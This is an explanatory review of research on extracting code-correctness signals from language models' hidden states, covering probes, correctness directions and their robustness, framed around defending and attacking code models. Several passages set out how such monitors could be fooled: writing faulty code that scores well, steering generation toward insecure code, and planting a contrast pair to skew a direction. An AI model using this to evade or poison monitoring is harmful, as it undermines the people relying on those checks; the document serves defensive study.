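# Using code-correctness judgements from model internals to attack and defend code models

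## What a correctness signal is and who could use it

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or reviews program code. These models often produce programs that read well but do the wrong thing. Testing every program takes time and requires someone to write the tests, so researchers have looked for earlier signs of errors in the numbers a model computes while producing its output. These numbers carry partial information about whether a program is correct. Defenders of a code model can use this information to catch faulty code, and attackers may be able to use it to get faulty code through.

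A model's output alone is not enough to judge whether its code is correct, as one small exercise shows. Task 121 of HumanEval, a collection of 164 Python tasks with tests, is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 3, 4, 5, 7 a correct program looks at 3 and 5 and returns 8. One language model's attempt starts at position 1 and moves in steps of two, so it looks at 4 and 7 and returns 7. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) computed how probable each program was as output of CodeLlama 7B, an open code model, and the wrong one was more probable. Asking the model how confident it was also failed to rank the correct program first. A score read from the model's internal numbers did rank it first, as Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness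 of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

Output probability measures how likely a model is to write a given text, which depends on style as well as function. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also used it to pick the one correct program out of four for tasks from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks call software libraries. Across four models, it found the correct program about 5 to 6% of the time, against 27.5% for random picking, so the models systematically assigned higher probabilities to wrong programs. A likely reason is that other language models wrote the three wrong programs, while the correct one was the benchmark's reference solution, so a bias toward machine-written style would favour the wrong programs. The internal score found the correct program in 50 to 56% of cases when the researchers built it from other tasks in the same benchmark.

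Style could also influence the internal score. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues point out that the two programs for task 121 differ in more than the fault. One uses a loop with a running total and the other uses a single expression, and they also have different variable names and different checks for oddness.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes a program, software splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector: information that components called attention heads collect from that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small network that works on the token alone. The hidden state is the vector as it stands after a given layer. If *h*(*l*) is a token's hidden state after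 layer *l*, then

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + attention output + network output.

Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so it produces about 131,000 of these numbers for every token it reads or writes. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the latest token. Ordinary users don't see any of the hidden states.

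To read correctness from hidden states, researchers first collect the states for programs whose test results they know. They then either train a probe, a small classifier that separates passing from failing programs, or compute a correctness direction, a vector along which the two groups differ. The score of a new program with hidden state *h* along a direction *v* is the dot product of *h* and *v* divided by the length of *v*, which measures how far *h* lies along *v*. Many studies take *h* at the last token, because by then the model has processed all the earlier tokens. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues use the score to compare candidate programs, since a single score does not show whether a program is right or wrong.

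With this procedure, a model can score code from any source, including code written by a person or by a closed model. The direction it uses is specific to that model and has no meaning in another model's hidden states.

A correctness signal can also be read before the model writes any code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model with 4 billion parameters would solve each of 444 programming problems on its first attempt. The probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.881; guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. There is no program to evaluate at that point, so the probe presumably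 measures how hard the problem is for the model.

Much of the signal in finished programs seems to be of the same sort. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and applied them to programs in another. The AUC was between 0.67 and 0.81 across all programs. Among programs for the same problem, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whichever method they used. The signal is therefore better for identifying which problems need testing than for choosing which of ten attempts to keep. Asking the model for a plain yes or no doesn't solve this, since the two models in the study judged their own programs with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

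### Correct code and secure code

A program is correct when it meets its specification, and most studies measure this by whether it passes a test suite. A program is secure when it has no weakness that an attacker could exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard list of weakness types.

Code can easily have one of these two properties without the other. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, show two model-written versions of a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. Only one checks that every file will land inside the folder. Both work when the archive is ordinary and the folder already exists. But if the archive contains a file path that leads upwards out of the folder, the version without the check writes wherever the path points, a weakness that the CWE lists as path traversal.

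The same study ran three code models on CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether the code for each task works and whether it has a particular security weakness. In Python, 88.0% of the programs by Qwen3-Coder (30B) worked, and 56.0% both worked and were secure. For DeepSeek-Coder (33B) the figures were 82.7% and 38.7%, so a perfect correctness signal would have classified all of its working programs as correct even though more than half of them were vulnerable.

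Code can also be secure because it does nothing. For example, an unpacking function that returns "False" without opening the archive never writes outside the folder. Sternfeld and colleagues note that a benchmark that checks only for weaknesses counts such code as secure, and so overstates how safe a model's output is.

Hidden states also carry information about security. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, built a security direction from pairs of secure and vulnerable programs and found that the hidden states often reflected a flaw while the model was writing it. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, help to show whether this is the same as the correctness signal. They switched off attention heads one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the relative probability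 of a safe and a vulnerable program, then ranked heads for correctness in the same way. For path traversal, only 4 of the 32 heads they selected for safety were also among the 32 for correctness. For unsafe deserialisation (loading stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code), the overlap was 25 of 64. At the selected heads, the safety and correctness directions pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A result about a security signal is therefore a reason to try the same method with a correctness signal, but only weak evidence that it will work.

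### Who can read the signal and who can change the code

What someone can do with the signal depends first on their access to the model. The provider has white-box access, so it holds the weights and can read every hidden state, and it also decides what goes into training. For a closed model, only the provider is in this position. Campos and colleagues note that probes on hidden states already serve as first-stage monitors, which pick out cases for a more resource-intensive check. These probes need little extra compute because they reuse values the model already computes.

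Anyone who downloads open weights has the same view of their own copy, and can steer or retrain it. They can affect what other people run only by passing on an altered model. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 by distributing a poisoned model on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models.

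A person who supplies training data can see and do much less. They can publish code and wait for a developer to collect it, but they can't see the model or its training. Such an attacker can plant harmful examples in the data, which is called poisoning. Yang and colleagues consider it realistic for these examples to make up less than 5% of the training set, and they criticise earlier studies that poisoned up to 20%.

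People who can only write prompts, or code that the model will read, have black-box access. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker of this kind who alters task descriptions, code or comments, observes the output and tries again. In the paper's scenario, the attacker has broken into the server or is an insider, but often neither would be necessary. If a public software project uses a code model to review contributions, any contributor can give the model text to read.

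Closed models do not expose their hidden states to outsiders, but an outsider can study a stand-in. One way to get one is to query the closed model through its public interface and train an imitation on the answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, describe such imitations as approximately equivalent white-box models that make further attacks easier. A simpler way is to download an open model and hope that it resembles the closed one. The resemblance hardly matters to a defender, since an open model can review code from any source. But an attacker needs code that misleads the stand-in to mislead the closed model too, and Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues did not test whether it would. The measurements of correctness signals cited so far all come from open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

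### Defensive uses and their hostile counterparts

Each defensive use of the signal has a hostile counterpart. In the table, "demonstrated" means an experiment used a correctness signal for that purpose and got the intended effect at least sometimes. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from security signals or from code models in general.

| Defensive use | Hostile counterpart | Defence | Attack |
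|---|---|---|---|
| Find tasks on which the model will probably fail | Find prompts that make it fail | Demonstrated | Inferred |
| Screen programs and keep the best-scoring ones | Write faulty code that scores well | Demonstrated | Inferred |
| Steer generation toward correct code | Steer it toward faulty code | Demonstrated, at a cost | Tried, without usable result |
| Check training data for planted faults | Plant examples that pass the check | Inferred | Inferred |

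Di Cicco's result gives good support for using the signal to find likely failures, but not every reported detector is as useful as it looks. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found an internal feature in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, that flagged 98.5% of the incorrect programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were incorrect. But the model failed about 70% of the tasks in that benchmark, so flagging every program would have been right about as often. The feature's AUC of around 0.6 is a fairer measure of its usefulness.

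An attacker with an open model could use a probe to look for prompts likely to produce insecure code. This is an inference from the work of Sternfeld and colleagues, who used their probes only for prediction. They made small changes to prompts and trained the probes on the resulting hidden states to predict, before generation, whether the model would write working and secure code. The mean AUC was 0.753 for weaknesses caused by missing input checks and 0.674 for those caused by one bad local choice, such as a weak algorithm.

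Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues screened programs by having each model write ten per task and ranking them by the internal score. With Mistral 7B on HumanEval, the top-ranked program passed its tests in 41.3% of tasks, compared with 38.0% for a randomly chosen one. A small gain is expected because the signal separates problems better than it separates attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues review attacks in which renaming a variable or adding code that never runs led a code model to a wrong prediction. Those attacks targeted the model's output, so they don't show whether such edits also change a correctness score.

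Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model writes, and it is the only use of a correctness signal that researchers have tried in both directions. Tahimic and Cheng steered toward correct code, which repaired 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Steering toward incorrect code made the model repeat a single token, which a developer would notice. Security directions look more promising for an attacker, because Wendlinger and colleagues describe a method that steers toward secure code or, with the sign changed, toward insecure code. Both kinds of attack require control of the running model, and an attacker with that control could also retrain it on bad examples.

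Checking training data has the least direct support. The defences that Chen and colleagues review search the data for outliers, remove them and retrain the model. A correctness score could in principle be another test for outliers, but an attacker who knew of the test could choose examples that score normally. The attacker may not need to do this, because many of the attacks in the survey by Yang and colleagues aim to make a model write unsafe code, which can still work correctly and so could pass a check for correctness alone.

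## Extracting the signal from a model's hidden states

A team can extract a correctness signal without changing the model. It needs to be able to read the model's hidden states, and it needs a few dozen tasks, each with a correct and an incorrect program. The basic method comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which describes how to find directions in a language model's hidden states that represent concepts such as truthfulness and honesty. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues adapted the method to code.

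### From contrast pairs to a score

The work starts with contrast pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. Hidden states carry a lot of information about the task, and subtracting one program's state from the other's removes much of it. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues paired the benchmarks' reference solutions with plausible but failed attempts by other language models. In BigCodeBench they kept the 457 of 1,140 tasks that Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash all failed. HumanEval is easier, so they had three small models each write ten programs per task and kept the 151 of 164 tasks with at least three failures.

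The model then reads each program together with its task description, without generating any text, while software stores the hidden states. Nothing in the input reveals which program is correct. To score new programs, the researchers switched to a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code. This prompt ends just before the answer, so its last token is at the point where the model would have to give its judgement.

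Next, the team chooses a token and a layer. The usual choice is the last token, though the team can instead average over all the program's tokens. Nobody knows the best layer in advance, so the team builds a direction at every layer and tests each one on a second set of pairs. It keeps the layer whose direction most often gives the correct program the higher score.

The simplest way to build a direction is to take the mean difference:

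*v* = *m*(correct) − *m*(incorrect),

where *m*(correct) is the average hidden state of the correct programs at that layer and *m*(incorrect) is the average for the incorrect ones. A new program's score along *v*, as defined earlier, is also called its projection onto *v*.

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two correct programs have the states (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the incorrect programs for the same two tasks have (1, 1) and (0, 2). The correct programs average (2.5, 1.5) and the incorrect ones average (0.5, 1.5), so the direction from incorrect to correct is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length, 2, gives (1, 0), and the four programs score 3, 2, 1 and 0 along it. Only the first number affects the score, because the second has the same average in both groups. A new program with the state (1.8, 5) would score 1.8, making it a better choice than a program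 that scores 1.2 on the same task.

### Why the order within the pairs matters

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used principal component analysis instead of the mean difference. This standard technique finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, then centred the differences by subtracting their average from each one. The direction was the first principal component, the axis along which the centred differences varied most. The analysis doesn't determine which end of the axis stands for correct code, so they used the labels to decide.

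Centring can remove the correctness signal. In the example, subtracting the incorrect state from the correct one gives (2, 0) for both pairs. The average is also (2, 0), so centring leaves (0, 0) for both pairs and there is no axis to find. Real hidden states vary more, so the calculation always returns an axis, but the axis may be useless. If the last incorrect program had the state (0, 1) instead of (0, 2), the differences would be (2, 0) and (2, 1). Centring would leave (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), which vary only in the second number. On that axis, the correct and incorrect programs of the first pair have the same score.

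Reversing the subtraction in one of the two pairs solves the problem. The differences become (2, 0) and (−2, −1), and centring leaves (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). The principal component now has the same direction as the mean difference, which is (2, 0.5) for these four states. More generally, if the correct program comes first in a randomly chosen share *p* of the pairs, centring preserves a fraction 4*p*(1 − *p*) of the variance due to the average difference between correct and incorrect programs. This fraction is 1 when *p* is 0.5, 0.36 when *p* is 0.9 and 0 when *p* is 1.

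The original method avoids this loss. For concepts, *Representation Engineering* pairs examples at random without using labels, so both orders are about equally common. For behaviours such as lying, where one text in each pair shows the behaviour by design, it reverses the sign of every second difference. It uses labels only at the end, to set the sign of the direction. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), an adaptation of the original software, also centres the vectors first, so the order in which a team supplies its pairs matters there too.

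Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues do not state the order they used. Their good results suggest that it varied, but not conclusively, because some pairs may differ more in correctness than others, and that variation would survive centring even with a fixed order. A team that builds its own direction can avoid the question by shuffling the order or using the mean difference.

The mean difference keeps everything that differs systematically between the two groups, including things unrelated to correctness, as Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues explain. Suppose that the second number in the example measured length and that the correct programs were longer, with the states (3, 2) and (2, 3). The direction would become (2, 1), and making a program one unit longer would raise its score by about 0.45 even if it worked no better. A principal component can exclude length if correctness causes most of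 the variation, but if length causes most of it, the component measures length instead of correctness. The same researchers compared 576 combinations of method, prompt, token, data and model, and found none that was best everywhere.

With so few pairs, an attacker who plants even one could change the direction. Adding a third pair with a difference of (0, 8) to the two original pairs in the example would make the average difference about (1.3, 2.7), and the score would depend mostly on the second number. Scaling every difference to length one before averaging would limit the damage, giving an average of about (0.7, 0.3). The attack and countermeasure follow from the arithmetic but remain untested on code models. The risk is greatest for a team that takes its contrast pairs from public sources without running the tests itself.

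### Picking the correct program out of four

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested their directions on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured selection accuracy, the share of tasks in which the one correct program out of four scored highest. They used 10% of the tasks to build the direction, 10% to choose the layer and 80% for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits.

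The internal score was compared with three measures of confidence. The first, output probability, is the average log-probability of the program's tokens. The second is the model's own rating of its confidence on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". The third is the probability the model gives to the answer "True" on a true-or-false question.

| Benchmark and model | Output probability | Rating | True or false | Internal score |
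|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 5.7% | 28.9% | 23.7% | 51.1% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0% | 38.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 4.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 50.3% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 6.4% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% |
| HumanEval, Mistral | 21.3% | 40.6% | 15.3% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 36.8% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 60.7% |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 21.3% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 41.4% |
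| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 36.5% | 31.0% | 9.9% | 44.0% |

Random picking should succeed 25% of the time, although the study's random picks happened to reach 27.5% on BigCodeBench and 30.6% on HumanEval. The internal score beat every alternative for every model, and all eight improvements were statistically significant. Its lead over the best alternative, including random picking, was 13.3 to 28.8 percentage points on BigCodeBench and 7.5 to 23.9 on HumanEval. Stated confidence was erratic. Qwen's was the second-best confidence measure for that model on BigCodeBench, but on HumanEval it found the correct program in only 7% of tasks, so it systematically favoured wrong ones.

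The accuracy of the internal score varied a lot between splits. For Mistral on BigCodeBench, the standard deviation over the ten splits was 10.6 points. Imperfect layer selection also lowered accuracy. OpenCoder reached 44.0% on HumanEval with the layer selected using the second set of pairs, while the best layer in hindsight would have given 56.5%. The second set contained only 15 pairs, so a layer could easily score highest by luck.

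Directions built from one set of tasks worked less reliably on another. Those built from MBPP+, a collection of beginner-level Python tasks, reached 25.8 to 47.8% on BigCodeBench and 32.2 to 39.9% on HumanEval. The researchers also had a language model invent 20 tasks and write a correct and an incorrect program for each. Directions built from these pairs reached 12.2 to 33.0% on BigCodeBench and 25.5 to 63.0% on HumanEval.

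In the invented tasks, the same model wrote both programs in each pair. In the benchmark pairs, however, authorship and correctness always coincide, so a direction could partly measure who wrote the code. The poor results on BigCodeBench with same-author pairs are consistent with that explanation. But each of those directions came from only five pairs, which is enough to explain erratic results.

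### Classifiers trained on test results

A direction ranks programs against each other, but a team often needs to know whether a single program is correct. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents OPENIA, which passes the last-layer hidden state at the last token of a model's answer to a small neural network that predicts whether the code is correct.

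To train this classifier, the researchers had five open models (1.3 to 13 billion parameters) write ten programs for each task, then ran the tests. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP (500 short Python problems) and DevEval (1,825 functions from existing software projects). A classifier trained on MBPP correctly judged 56 to 69% of the programs written for HumanEval. When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, accuracy was 73 to 79%.

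These figures should be compared with the accuracy of a classifier that gives the same answer every time. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved HumanEval tasks in 79% of its attempts, so calling every program correct would have been right 79% of the time, while OPENIA was right 65% of the time. For Magicoder, calling every program correct would have been right 73% of the time, compared with 56% for OPENIA. For the other three models, OPENIA beat a constant answer by about 5 to 13 percentage points. On DevEval, OPENIA's accuracy was higher, at 75 to 86%, but between 75 and 88% of those programs were incorrect, so calling every program incorrect would have been nearly as accurate.

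Bui and colleagues also asked the models directly whether their own code was correct, and the models judged it poorly. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B's figures are consistent with calling every program correct, while those for Magicoder and CodeLlama 7B are consistent with calling every program incorrect. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given only the task and the code, was right in 93 to 97% of cases. Its accuracy fell to between 70 and 87% on DevEval, where OPENIA did better than o4-mini for four of the five models. The correctness of code in a project often depends on other files, which o4-mini was not given. Since o4-mini dates from 2025, a newer model with access to the whole project would probably do better.

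OPENIA reads hidden states from a fixed place, which is not always a good one. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the task is to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. Three models wrote nearly identical functions that check for a sum of two squares instead. OPENIA classified CodeLlama's answer as incorrect but the other two as correct. It read the last word of the explanation after the code, which was "correctly" in one answer and "False" in the others.

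AutoProbe, the alternative that Vu and colleagues propose, selects its layers and tokens during training. It collects hidden states at the first and last tokens of the answer and the first and last tokens of the code, from layers at regular intervals. Each of these states receives a weight:

*a*(*i*) = exp(*w* · *h*(*i*)) / Σ exp(*w* · *h*(*j*)),

where *h*(*i*) is one of the collected states, *w* is a vector that training adjusts, and the sum runs over all the collected states. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from program to program. AutoProbe multiplies each state by its weight, combines the results into one vector and passes that to a classifier. Training adjusts *w* and the classifier together. In a test on one model, the weights raised accuracy from 70 to 76%.

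The gain was less consistent across models. When trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, AutoProbe was right in 63 to 71% of cases. It beat OPENIA for four of six models and did slightly worse for the other two. Even trying every available layer at the four tokens and keeping the best one in hindsight gave only 66 to 77%. Better selection therefore cannot close most of the gap to o4-mini, which reached 91 to 97% in this comparison.

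AutoProbe looks strongest on security, where its accuracy is 82 to 91%, compared with 50 to 69% for o4-mini. But Vu and colleagues counted a program as secure if two code scanners, Bandit and CodeQL, found no problems, so the probe learned to predict the scanners' output, including their mistakes. A team could run the scanners instead. These results are therefore better evidence that hidden states contain security information than that the probe finds weaknesses other tools would miss.

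### Signals for single lines and for coding agents

Developers who know that a program is wrong still have to find the fault. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes PtTrust, a system that predicts which lines of an incorrect program contain the error. It uses the hidden states of every token from roughly the first quarter of the layers. If a model produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, a 1,000-token answer produces more than 8 million numbers per layer.

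PtTrust therefore compresses the hidden states first. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This stage needs no labels, so a company can use its own code collection. The collection should also include faulty code, which the researchers create by deleting lines or swapping them within one program or between two. They then train a classifier on the compressed states, using programs with their faulty lines marked. Huang and colleagues report that about a hundred such programs are enough to outperform earlier methods, and that a classifier trained on Python also works on Java. Developers could mark faulty lines during code review, although their marks would be less reliable than test results.

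*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) mentions two other approaches. *CodeCircuit*, by He and colleagues, predicts correctness from attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal components contribute to its output. This requires full access to the model and presumably much more computing than reading one vector. Gros and Devanbu estimate how uncertain a model is about separate parts of a program, so that a later repair can change as little as possible. Making these estimates match real error rates requires examples with known faulty parts.

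Silva and colleagues studied coding agents. An agent reads files in an existing project, edits them, runs tests and revises its work over many steps, so the program keeps changing. They ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks of real software projects, SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. This gave 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. They saved the hidden states at every fifth token the agent wrote and tested each version of the code. Then they trained linear probes to predict the test results from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state.

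Probes predicting whether the current version passes all its tests reached an AUC of 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna, with the best results in the middle layers. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 0.50, so the probes were not just memorising noise. They may still be detecting something simpler than correctness. Every task starts with code that fails its tests, so a probe that only detects how far the agent has progressed would also score above 0.5.

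The probes could also predict test results several steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current version of the code to 0.55 for the version 25 steps later on SWE-Bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench Pro. Silva and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about edits the agent has not yet made. However, a test result stays the same until the next edit, and the median run contains only two edits, so the result 25 steps ahead may often be the same as the current one. A probe that recognises difficult tasks would also have some success however many steps ahead it predicts, which could explain why the AUC at 50 steps was still about 0.52 and 0.60 on the two benchmarks.

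### Labels, access and computing

The five designs with reported procedures all need white-box access, but they differ greatly in how much labelled data and computing they use.

| Design | What it reads | Labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues) | Last token at one layer, for code from any source | 15 or 46 pairs to build it and as many to choose the layer | 3.75 seconds to build, 0.4 seconds per task to score |
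| OPENIA (Bui and colleagues) | Last token at the last layer, for the model's own code | Test results for 4,600 to 4,900 programs when trained on MBPP | Training of a small classifier |
| AutoProbe (Vu and colleagues) | Four tokens at regularly spaced layers, for the model's own code | Test results as for OPENIA, or scanner reports for security | About 16 GB of memory in one test |
| PtTrust (Huang and colleagues) | Every token at early layers | About 100 programs with marked lines | Training of an autoencoder on a large code collection |
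| Agent probes (Silva and colleagues) | Every fifth token the agent writes, at five layers | Test results for 79,480 edits | 22,714 agent runs to collect the data |

A direction takes by far the least computation to set up. For comparison, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues trained RankEF, a separate model that ranks programs by their text. Generating its training programs, testing them and training the model took 172 hours of processor time. RankEF then needed 0.2 seconds less per task, so by their estimate it would have to rank about 3 million tasks before it saved time overall. For AutoProbe, the choice of tokens matters most. Using every token instead of four took 18 times as much memory, made training take over 100 times as long, and gave worse predictions.

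Directions are easy for attackers to extract too. As these experiments show, anyone who downloads an open model can do so using public benchmarks. A defender could keep its contrast pairs secret, but an attacker could collect other pairs and build a substitute. The results with MBPP+ suggest that the quality of such a substitute would vary. On BigCodeBench, a direction from MBPP+ found the correct program in 47.8% of tasks with Mistral, close to the 51.1% for a direction from BigCodeBench itself, but in only 25.8% with CodeLlama. These figures measure only how well each direction ranks programs, so how closely an attacker's scores would agree with the defender's remains untested.

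## Checking that the signal tracks correctness

A direction can rank programs well without measuring correctness. In most benchmarks, correct and incorrect programs also differ in length, style and authorship, and any of these differences could produce high selection accuracy. Before relying on a score, a team should test it on tasks from another source, repeat the extraction with different prompts, tokens and methods, and compare the results with predictions from simple cues such as length. If the team wants to steer the model, it also needs evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

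### Other prompts, tokens and tasks

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues compared 576 combinations of seven choices (2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4). They built directions with the mean difference or principal component analysis, and they took the hidden state at the last token or averaged it over the program's tokens. They used three prompts to build directions and two to score programs. The pairs came from three sources, and the tests covered two benchmarks and four models. The neutral prompt shows only the task and the code, and a second prompt asks the model to consider how correct the code is. The third tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect program. This gives away the label, so the researchers used the third prompt only to build directions.

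The mean difference generally beat principal components on both benchmarks, and no other setting had the same best choice on both. When the pairs came from the same benchmark as the test, the mean difference averaged 56.7% on BigCodeBench and 52.8% on HumanEval. The averages over both methods were 52% and 50%, which implies about 47% for principal components on each. Centring may explain part of this gap, since it can remove the correctness signal when most pairs have the same order.

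The best token position differed between the benchmarks. With the mean difference and the neutral prompt, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71 to 77% on BigCodeBench, and using the last token gave 48 to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65 to 75% and averaging gave 50 to 64%. The prompt used to score programs also had to match the one used to build the direction. On BigCodeBench, last-token directions built with the prompt about correctness reached 63 to 69% when the researchers scored programs with the same prompt, but only 37 to 55% with the neutral one.

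Even the prompt's format seems to matter. The setup closest to the original study reached only 40 to 43% on BigCodeBench, compared with the 50 to 56% that study reported. The researchers confirmed the original figures in a separate check, so the gap probably comes from how they assembled the prompt. The original software joined the parts into plain text, while theirs used a structured format such as the model's chat template.

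Changing the source of the pairs had the largest effect on BigCodeBench. Mean accuracy fell from 52% with pairs from BigCodeBench itself to 35% with pairs from MBPP+ and 22% with pairs from invented tasks, which is no better than guessing. On HumanEval, it fell only from 50% to 43% and 42%, respectively. The source of the pairs accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench but 18% on HumanEval, where the choice of model and the way of building the direction mattered more.

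The mean difference also lost its advantage on BigCodeBench when the pairs came from another dataset. With pairs from MBPP+, it averaged 35.2%, almost the same as the 35% average across both methods. Part of its earlier lead may therefore come from peculiarities of BigCodeBench, which the mean difference retains whether or not they relate to correctness. The setup that reached 71 to 77% fell to between 16 and 28% with pairs from the invented tasks, which again fits the suspicion that the directions partly reflect who wrote the code.

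In their tests across programming languages, Campos and colleagues also compared probes with the probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct, a simpler score that needs no training.

| Model and score | AUC, same language | AUC, another language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
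| gpt-oss-20b, probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |

For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the probe lost its entire lead. For Qwen3-Coder, the remaining lead was not statistically significant. When the researchers trained Qwen3-Coder's probe on BigCodeBench and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it did worse than the probability of "Yes", with an AUC of 0.697 against 0.815. A team that moves a probe to a new project should therefore check that it still beats the probability of "Yes" there.

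### Programs that differ only in the fault

If incidental differences between programs weaken the signal, program pairs without them should give a better direction. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested this by breaking correct programs in one place.

The researchers copied the benchmarks' reference solutions and applied one of 20 small edits to each copy. Some edits changed an operator, such as "+" to "−" or "==" to "!=". Others deleted a statement or made a function return "True". The software checked data types to avoid edits that would crash the code at once, such as subtracting one string from another. They then ran the tests and kept only the copies that failed, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

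For a second version of the data, they had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite the faulty copies without changing what the code does, for example by renaming variables. A rewrite can accidentally repair a fault or add a new one, so they ran the tests again and kept only the rewritten copies that failed in the same way as before. This left 9,585 copies for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval.

Finally, they built mean-difference directions from the pairs, used further pairs to choose the layer, and tested each direction on two tasks. The first was to tell a correct program from its faulty copy in held-out pairs. The second was the usual task of picking the one correct program out of four, where the three incorrect programs are independent attempts by language models.

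The directions scored the correct program higher in 83.3% of unseen pairs on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares their accuracy when choosing among four programs, where guessing gives 25%, with that of mean-difference directions from other sources.

| Source of the pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, ordinary failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
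| MBPP+, ordinary failed attempts | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Invented tasks | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Same benchmark, single-fault copies | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Same benchmark, single-fault copies and rewrites | 19.0% | 48.5% |

On BigCodeBench, the single-fault directions did worse than guessing, even though they came from the same tasks. This was partly because the best layer for separating copies was a poor one for ranking independent attempts. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own programs raised accuracy to 32.9%. The best layer in hindsight gave 36.8%, far below the 61.6% for directions from ordinary failures. Using every available copy instead of one per task raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 85.9%, but accuracy at choosing among four attempts stayed at 19.1%. On HumanEval, single-fault directions came within about 5 points of those from ordinary failures, so how much the two kinds of error have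 in common depends on the benchmark.

A result below 25% means a direction tends to score incorrect programs above correct ones. Length is one possible reason. Deleting a statement was the most common edit on BigCodeBench, at about 31%, so faulty copies may often be shorter than their originals. The direction could then give higher scores to longer programs, including long but incorrect attempts by language models. The study did not test this explanation.

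Adding the rewritten copies changed little, and the researchers conclude that the direction does not seem to depend on surface features such as names. But they rewrote only the faulty copies, so the rewriting model's style appeared only in incorrect programs and could have become a cue for incorrectness. A better control would rewrite the correct programs too. The researchers also didn't measure how much a rewrite changes the score of a single program, which is what matters to an attacker.

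### Why small inserted faults need their own test

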